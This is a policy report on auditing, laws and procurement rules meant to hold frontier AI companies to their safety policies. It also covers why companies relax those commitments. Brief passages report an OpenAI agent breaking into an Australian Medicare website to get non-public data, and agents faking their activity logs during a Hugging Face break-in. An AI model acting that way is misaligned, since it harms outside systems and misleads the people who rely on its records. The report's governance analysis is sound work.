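Competition between auditors can make this worse. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argued that a credible audit market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. A thorough audit of a frontier company would take many weeks of expensive staff time. If the Accord treats a quick audit as equally good, a company has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

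Auditors who call for stricter rules are right that they have an incentive to go easy on the clients who pay them, though they may also hope to shut out cheaper rivals. Financial auditing has faced the same problem for much longer. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires a committee of the board, not management, to hire a listed company's auditor, and bars auditors from selling many other services to the same client. It also created a public body that inspects the auditors' work. Companies still pay for their own financial audits, so client payment can work if someone checks the auditor.

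The Accord's board committees could take over hiring auditors immediately, without a new law. This would help only if the committee members were independent of the chief executive in practice.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives unusually direct evidence of what happens when companies no longer choose their auditors. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator.

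The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.

- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not withhold payment over a bad result.

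- Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.

- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

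Pollution also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings vary). The drop was modest overall but came mainly from the plants that polluted most. The regulator could already punish plants that broke the limits, and now it had better information about which ones did.

Back-checks can work without repeating every measurement. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and inspectors recheck one reading in five, the inspectors have about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one falsified reading. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

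### Applying the Gujarat design to AI companies

A version for the Accord could start with a pool of qualified auditors. The six companies would pay into a fund held by a third party, perhaps NIST, which would draw an auditor for each company and exclude anyone with a recent financial tie to it. A second team would then repeat part of the work. It might recheck 20 of the 100 test records the auditor had examined, or attack a safeguard the auditor had reported as sound. AISI or CAISI could do some of the technical back-checks, if they had the money and the companies agreed.

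Randomly assigning auditors would be harder than in Gujarat. Few organisations understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and some of those already work with the companies. OpenAI, for example, gives METR and Apollo Research access to its models in a pilot of embedded assessments. Excluding every group with such a tie might leave too few auditors. A new auditor would also need months to learn a company's systems, so it would make sense for each assignment to last two or three years.

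Back-checks are harder too, because competent auditors can honestly disagree about whether a company's monitoring is adequate, while inspectors who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. An AI company can also change a model or a filter between the two visits, so it would have to keep its records and a copy of the tested version for the second team to examine.

The most serious difference is that Gujarat's regulator had a legal limit to enforce and the power to punish plants, and the Accord has neither. Accurate audits might still change a company's behaviour if directors, investors or customers saw them, but the experiment doesn't show that honest reporting is enough without a regulator.

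False readings may not be the main risk in AI either. A company can get a good report by asking an honest auditor a narrow question, and assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would not prevent that. Someone other than the company would also have to set the minimum scope of the audit.

### Proposals for audit levels and approved auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

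Levels like these would make it harder to pass off a light audit as a thorough one. If two signatories announced that they had met the Accord's auditing commitment, readers could see that one had allowed a two-week review and the other had given its auditor permanent access. A company could also name a level in its safety policy, which would be more precise than promising "independent review". Readers would still need the auditor's findings, because a company could have a high level of auditing and weak safeguards.

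Desai's proposals are closer to the rules for other professional auditors. She wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Auditors would also state in their reports what they left out. She recommends accreditation where appropriate, and warns that smaller developers could not take part if audits became too expensive. Schellman is already accredited for this kind of work and could gain customers if companies adopted her proposals. The disclosure rules would cost little, though, and would also apply to Schellman.

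Government approval would go further. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to watch the certifiers closely.

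Gujarat's experience suggests that approval alone is not enough, because the auditors who reported so many false readings under the old system already had the regulator's approval. Government approval also gives officials influence over which auditors a company may use, which is a particular concern given that the White House reportedly removed a CAISI director partly because of his ties to Anthropic. An approval body would need published criteria, a way for rejected auditors to appeal, and back-checks that could get an auditor removed from the list.

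## Laws and government purchasing rules that bind companies to their policies

Nobody could fine a company under the White House Accord, even if an auditor working under it found that the company had ignored its own safety policy. California's attorney general can seek such a fine under a state law that took effect in January 2026. New York has passed a similar law. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines and lets a regulator run its own tests on models.

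### How a law makes a company's own document binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the law's term for a frontier safety policy. A developer that doesn't follow its framework can be fined.

Suppose a company's framework promises a trial with novices before the release of any model that might help someone make a pathogen. SB 53 doesn't mention such trials, but the company would break the law if it skipped the one it promised, while a competitor that never promised a trial would not. Similarly, the US Federal Trade Commission has long been able to take action against a company that breaks its own privacy policy.

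Brookings calls SB 53 an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. New York copied most of the approach. The EU puts general duties in its AI Act and the details in a Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
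| What they must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Under the Code, summaries where needed; the full documents go to the AI Office |
| Must they follow their own policy? | Yes | Yes | Signatories of the Code promise to |
| Who checks | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office | The AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
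| How they may change the policy | Freely, if they publish the change and reasons within 30 days | The same | Freely within the Code's requirements, if they send the update to the AI Office within five business days |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. California's maximum for one violation would be less than an hour of that company's revenue, but SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a long breach might lead to several fines.

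### What California can and cannot check

Under SB 53, a framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. With each new model, a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping control.

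A company can weaken its framework without anyone's approval, and the reasons it publishes don't have to be good. Read literally, the law would let it drop a promise, release a model and announce the change almost a month later, although a court might hold it to the published version until then.

SB 53 gives state officials no power to demand a model for testing, so they have to rely on published documents, confidential reports and employees. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, explains how developers report incidents and submit summaries of the risks from internal use. Large developers must send these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Staff who work on such risks can report violations to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate.

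These channels may not be enough. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### What New York adds

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went further than SB 53. It prohibited companies from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

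The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the prohibition and repeats much of SB 53 word for word, but it differs in some useful ways. Companies must describe their practices "in detail" and report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, and pay for the office that oversees them. That office can write new rules on what companies must report or publish, so New York could tighten its requirements without a new law.

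New York's AI oversight office is still small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September. Registration opened on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

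### What the EU requires

The AI Act imposes duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the risk is serious enough, the European Commission can require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

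The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to meet these duties. A signatory writes a safety framework, follows it, and sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission can fine a signatory that breaks its framework only if the company has also broken the Act, so the link between a company's promise and a fine is less direct than in California. But the AI Office can judge whether the company's safety measures are good enough, while California's attorney general mainly checks whether the company kept its promises and told the truth.

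The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had classified the model as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the misalignment safeguards that the framework required at that level.

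OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was complying with the law. It argued that the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Precision matters once a policy has legal force, because the company can use an unclear sentence as a defence, and a court must then decide what the company promised.

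In another allegation, made in September, the Midas Project said OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra model, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to settle, since anyone can check whether a company published a document.

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation into the February complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mission Local. Only he can sue under SB 53, so neither the Midas Project nor a victim can enforce the law if he decides not to act.

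### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a flaw in the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

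Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and texts that the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

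*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the government was angry about the delay. The table below counts each deadline from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the breach.

| Rule | Deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | No. The law was not in force and uses California's definition of an incident |
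| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Unclear. The agent was internal and the victim was outside the EU |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | Probably not. The breach doesn't seem to fit any of the four kinds of incident |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | |

California's definition excludes most incidents of this kind. A company must report stolen or altered model weights, or a loss of control, only if someone is hurt or killed. It must also report harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and any case where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nothing in the published account suggests that the Medicare agent deceived its developer in this way.

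The Hugging Face break-in came closer to the reporting threshold because the agents faked parts of their activity logs. But a state emergency official told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was about hacking, so the official probably relied on the law's requirement that the deception increase catastrophic risk.

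The EU Code has the category that best fits the Medicare breach, because it covers cyberattacks that cause no deaths. But the AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so purely internal use can fall outside it. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty covers harm in other countries.

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The company would have reported to officials in California, New York or the European Union, who could then have decided whether to pass the information on. California's 24-hour rule does require companies to warn the authority best placed to act, but only if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law lets officials share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New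 Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share the reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

A spokesperson for California's emergency office said SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable because a company that reviews billions of runs could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. A narrower rule could require the company to notify the owner of any outside system its agent enters without permission. That rule would have given Australia a warning in August without adding paperwork for regulators.

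After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026). Australia's government plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Whether binding laws encourage companies to promise less

If a company can be fined only for breaking its own promises, its lawyers have a reason to remove the most specific ones. They could change "We will test for biological risks before every release" to "we will test where appropriate".

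The incentive to write vague policies grows with the fine. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a particular promise and a 50% chance of receiving the maximum fine if it does. Under California's $1 million maximum, the expected cost of making that promise is $50,000, which a large developer would hardly notice. Under a $300 million maximum, it is $15 million. A law with heavy fines therefore needs firm rules on what a policy must contain, or companies will have good reason to keep their policies vague. In California, breaking a promise also brings bad publicity and legal fees, so even a small fine may influence the wording.

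SB 53 does little to prevent this. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. Companies only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably comply by writing a vague paragraph on each of the ten topics.

Companies can also put their legal commitments in a separate document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This lets the company make ambitious promises in the voluntary policy without risking that each one becomes a legal duty. But readers who assume that California can enforce the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may be wrong.

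It's hard to tell whether the laws have already made policies weaker. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both loosened some commitments after California passed SB 53 or while it was considering the bill, but competition and the difficulty of measuring risk could explain those changes equally well.

The EU Code sets minimum requirements for what a company's policy contains. A signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must normally define tiers based on measurable model capabilities, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It must also say who is responsible and explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions. A policy without capability thresholds, such as Cohere's in METR's survey, would not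 meet these requirements.

Signatories still choose where each tier begins, and a company could set its tiers so high that no model reaches them for years. The AI Office can challenge that choice, but it would need evidence that a lower tier was already dangerous. Tests by AISI and CAISI can help provide that evidence.

AEI's report argues that laws should start by requiring transparency rather than prescribing detailed rules, because AI changes faster than such rules can. The tests that Anthropic fixed in advance in 2023 soon became outdated, and a law that had copied them would have too. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying the questions a policy must answer and letting companies update the methods. For example, a law could require every policy to state which test result would stop a release, but let the company choose the test.

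New York may find a compromise by using its power to write rules. Its office could decide that "in detail" means a named test, a number and a responsible executive for each threshold, and revise that requirement as testing improves.

### What government testers could add to enforcement

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The state's attorney general has no laboratory for testing frontier models. The report concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

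Government test results could serve as evidence under SB 53, which bans materially false statements about compliance but excuses those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Suppose a company announces that its model is below its cyber threshold, and CAISI then finds that the model is well above it. The original announcement might be excusable, but that defence becomes much weaker if the company repeats the claim after reading CAISI's report.

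California could use the result only if CAISI agreed to publish or share it, and CAISI has kept its tests of recent American models private. The attorney general would usually also need internal records of how the company applied its threshold.

SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate national and international standards. A finished NIST guide on misuse would therefore give the attorney general a more useful standard to compare with a company's practice than NIST's draft does.

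SB 53 goes further for incident reports by letting the emergency office accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules, if the document's standards are at least as strict. This could make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that choose to follow it, because they would then break California law if they failed to meet its standards. The definition of a control incident in the October 2026 guidance on AI agents seems to fit the Medicare breach, but it's unclear whether the guidance's reporting advice is strict enough for California to accept.

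Regulators can also ask questions that invited experts cannot. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it handled the failure. Their investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The attorney general, who is also investigating, has no reason to accept such limits.

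Companies might respond to this kind of power by sharing less with government testers. If AISI's findings could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would want to review every document first, and engineers might stop mentioning problems that AISI hadn't found.

American aviation separates collecting safety reports from enforcing the rules. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. A similar arrangement for AI could let AISI or CAISI keep most findings confidential and pass only a short list of serious ones to the regulator, such as a company's release of a dangerous model after a clear warning. Companies would know in advance what the testers had to report. The regulator could still gather its own evidence, as the EU AI Office can.

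### Attempts at federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

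An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has faced any of these so far. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Companies reasonably object to following several sets of rules. The Medicare case alone involves three deadlines. But the California and New York laws share most of their wording, so a developer can write one framework for both. A federal law could use the same text and give CAISI a testing role, which neither state can do. If Congress instead blocked the state laws without replacing them, no American law would require large developers to follow their own safety policies.

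### Purchasing as a lever

A government can also bind companies by contract. An agency could require a supplier to follow its own published safety policy, give notice before changing it and let government testers examine the model. If the supplier broke the policy, the agency could cancel the contract. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly lied about its compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. For a large contract, that could far exceed a $1 million fine.

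In March 2026 CAISI made an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, on evaluating AI for government use. A supplier that did badly in CAISI's evaluations might lose sales. But evaluating a product only gives the buyer information about that product. To make companies follow their safety policies, GSA would also have to write those policies into its contracts.

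In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies buying large language models to obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy and a model or system card. This requirement is part of rules meant to ensure that models are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies could request the supplier's safety policy in the same way.

A government buyer may also want fewer safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. These restrictions were not capability thresholds, but the dispute showed that a government can also use its purchasing power against a company's limits.

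A federal contract can weaken state law. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. For example, if an agency's contract required a company to keep a model's risk assessment secret, the company might not have to publish the summary that SB 53 requires.

Purchasing rules also affect only companies that want to sell to the government. They would do little about a foreign developer that gives its models away, or about a model that a company uses only internally, unless the contract covered the company's whole safety policy and not just the product it sells.

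### Bills to put AISI and CAISI on a legal footing

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, promised a law that would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Two years later, AISI still has no law establishing it.

American proposals differ on whether testing should be compulsory. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have established what is now CAISI in law and kept its work with companies voluntary. It passed a committee but lapsed at the end of that Congress. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Representative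 Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he wants a federal AI Safety Institute with the power to regulate reinforcement learning.

A law that kept testing voluntary would protect the testers without giving companies much new reason to hide things from them. Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term and require CAISI to publish a summary of its tests within a few months of a model's release. These changes would address the sudden removal of one director and the halt in public reports, but a company could still refuse to submit a model.

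Compulsory testing would close that gap. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would assign it to the Energy Department, which knows a great deal about nuclear weapons but doesn't have CAISI's working relationships with AI companies. Congress could instead give another agency the power to demand models and impose fines, while CAISI continues its voluntary research.

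## Why companies relax or break their commitments, and what has held them to their word

A company that finds a promise in its safety policy too burdensome can keep it anyway, break it quietly or rewrite it. Which option serves the company best depends on how heavy the burden is, how likely outsiders are to notice a breach, and what they could do about it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has promised to run a trial with novices before it releases any model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The trial would delay the next model and cost $200 million in lost sales. If the company skipped the trial and outsiders found out, it would lose $500 million through cancelled contracts, legal costs and resignations. The chance that they would find out is 20%.

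The expected penalty for breaking the promise is the loss multiplied by the chance of being caught, or $100 million. That is less than the trial costs, so a company that considered only money would skip the trial. If government evaluation raised the chance of being caught to 50%, the expected penalty would be $250 million, and keeping the promise would be cheaper.

| Invented situation | Cost of keeping the promise | Loss if caught | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
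|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little outside testing | $200 million | $500 million | 20% | $100 million | Break it |
| Government evaluation | $200 million | $500 million | 50% | $250 million | Keep it |
| Certain detection, mild consequences | $200 million | $150 million | 100% | $150 million | Break it |
| Mild consequences, but competitors wait too | $60 million | $150 million | 50% | $75 million | Keep it |

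With a $500 million loss, the company breaks even at a 40% chance of being caught. With a $150 million loss, no amount of testing is enough, because being caught costs less than keeping the promise. Customers, investors or courts would have to make the loss larger. Alternatively, as the last row shows, if competitors have to run the same trial, the company loses fewer sales by waiting, and even a mild penalty can be enough.

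The table leaves out the option of rewriting the promise. Suppose that doing so openly would cost the company $50 million in criticism and lost trust. That is cheaper than either running the trial or risking a breach, even with government evaluation. Better testing could therefore lead a company to revise its promise publicly instead of breaking it secretly. Outsiders would know what the company was promising, but the company still wouldn't run the trial.

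Executives don't make decisions from a table like this, and many want to avoid a catastrophe for its own sake. Still, in most of the known cases since 2025, companies openly revised their commitments or published documents late. Outsiders have had little chance of finding secret breaches, so there may have been some of those too.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk, since a criminal could use the other model instead.

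OpenAI set conditions on using the clause. It must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

OpenAI's announcement summarized these conditions in one line, saying that it "may adjust our requirements", which Fortune (2025) reported had drawn criticism. The conditions are stricter than that line suggests, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The comparison with the competitor also sets a weak minimum, because OpenAI could satisfy it with very few safeguards if the least careful developer with a dangerous model had almost none.

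Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this separately in public.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through its usage rules and investigations instead. The change made a mandatory test optional, though dividing the work this way may be sensible.

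Government testers could check what OpenAI said about a competitor's safeguards, because they test models from several companies.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. The company removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026 and gave three reasons when it announced the change.

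- **Its tests did not give clear answers.** Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

- **Governments had not stepped in.** Anthropic had hoped that a model's crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It found that policymakers had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

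- **One company could not meet the highest requirements alone.** RAND had concluded that its top level of security for model weights was not currently possible, and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

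Anthropic removed the promise before it had forced the company to stop. In the new policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". This is like rewriting the commitment in the invented example, and Anthropic was open about doing so.

Observers disagree about whether that counts as breaking its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely think it does, and that some of them now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change. It did publish the new text and its reasons, and its board had the authority to approve the revision. But a promise to pause is most useful when the company would lose a lot by pausing, and anyone who had relied on this one learned that the company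 could withdraw it as that time approached.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds. The promise makes no exception for what competitors do. But the text also lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and it names nobody to decide whether a change goes too far.

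Anthropic's earlier promises had some effect on its behaviour. The company says it developed better filters for biological and chemical requests to comply with its policy, and it put the required safeguards in place in May 2025. It could do so alone and at a reasonable cost. When a later promise looked unaffordable, the company changed the policy.

Many people in the industry agree that competition is the main obstacle. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. In the invented example, such tools would reduce what the company loses by keeping its promise, which testing alone cannot do.

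### xAI's missed deadline

The Seoul commitments gave companies until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. On 10 February, xAI (2025) published a document marked as a draft. It covered only future models "not currently in development", so it did not apply to any model the company was selling or building. xAI promised an updated version within three months.

The draft also left its thresholds blank, with examples in brackets. The threshold on a test of practical virology was "X%", with 15% as the example. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, and the best AI models 35.4%. Safeguards would be adequate only if Grok, xAI's model, stayed within the thresholds, so a 15% limit would have required safeguards that stopped a leading model from answering many questions it could otherwise get right. But xAI had not committed to 15% or any other figure.

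The three-month deadline xAI had set itself passed on 10 May. The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed it, and Wiggers (2025) reported this three days after the deadline in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. xAI does not appear to have given a public reason. Its finished framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days late. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the biggest change from the draft was the removal of the evaluation thresholds.

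In July, after missing the deadline for its framework but before finishing it, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had never joined the White House commitments on such reports, but had promised in Seoul to disclose what its models could do. xAI published the card in August.

xAI was more punctual when it faced a legal deadline. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI (2025) dated its next framework 30 December, two days earlier, and wrote in it that the document complied with the law. One case proves little, and by then the company had more practice at writing such documents. But it is the nearest thing to a direct comparison, since the same company was late with a voluntary document and on time with a compulsory one. The law did not make the document's contents any stronger.

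### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's dispute was about when it had to publish what it had promised. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, its term for a system card. About three weeks later it published a six-page card, which critics said had too little detail to show how Google had tested for dangerous abilities. It published a fuller card towards the end of April.

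Google said it had not published a model card because the March release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company would publish one when it made the model generally available. A gradual release can help a developer find problems, and a card written too early might describe a model that is about to change. But people could already use the model, so calling the release experimental did not reduce any danger it posed.

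In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models.

Both sides can cite the Seoul text. It commits companies to report publicly on their models' abilities and limitations, but it sets no deadline and does not define a release. Companies must also explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risk, "if at all". A rule requiring companies to publish a model's card on the first day anyone outside the company can use the model would have prevented most of the argument, and checking compliance would not require access to the model.

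### How companies did on their 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to measure how well companies keep their commitments in general, which individual disputes don't show. It covers eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration. Seven of the companies made them in July 2023, and the other nine did so over the following year.

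The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the original wording, such as whether the company limited access to model weights to staff who needed it. A company received a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

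The average score was 52.3% of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest with 13.3%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other companies averaged 39.0%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 16.7% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with 92.2%, but many earned those points automatically because they made no such products. The results for individual questions varied just as widely:

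| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 7 of 16 |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

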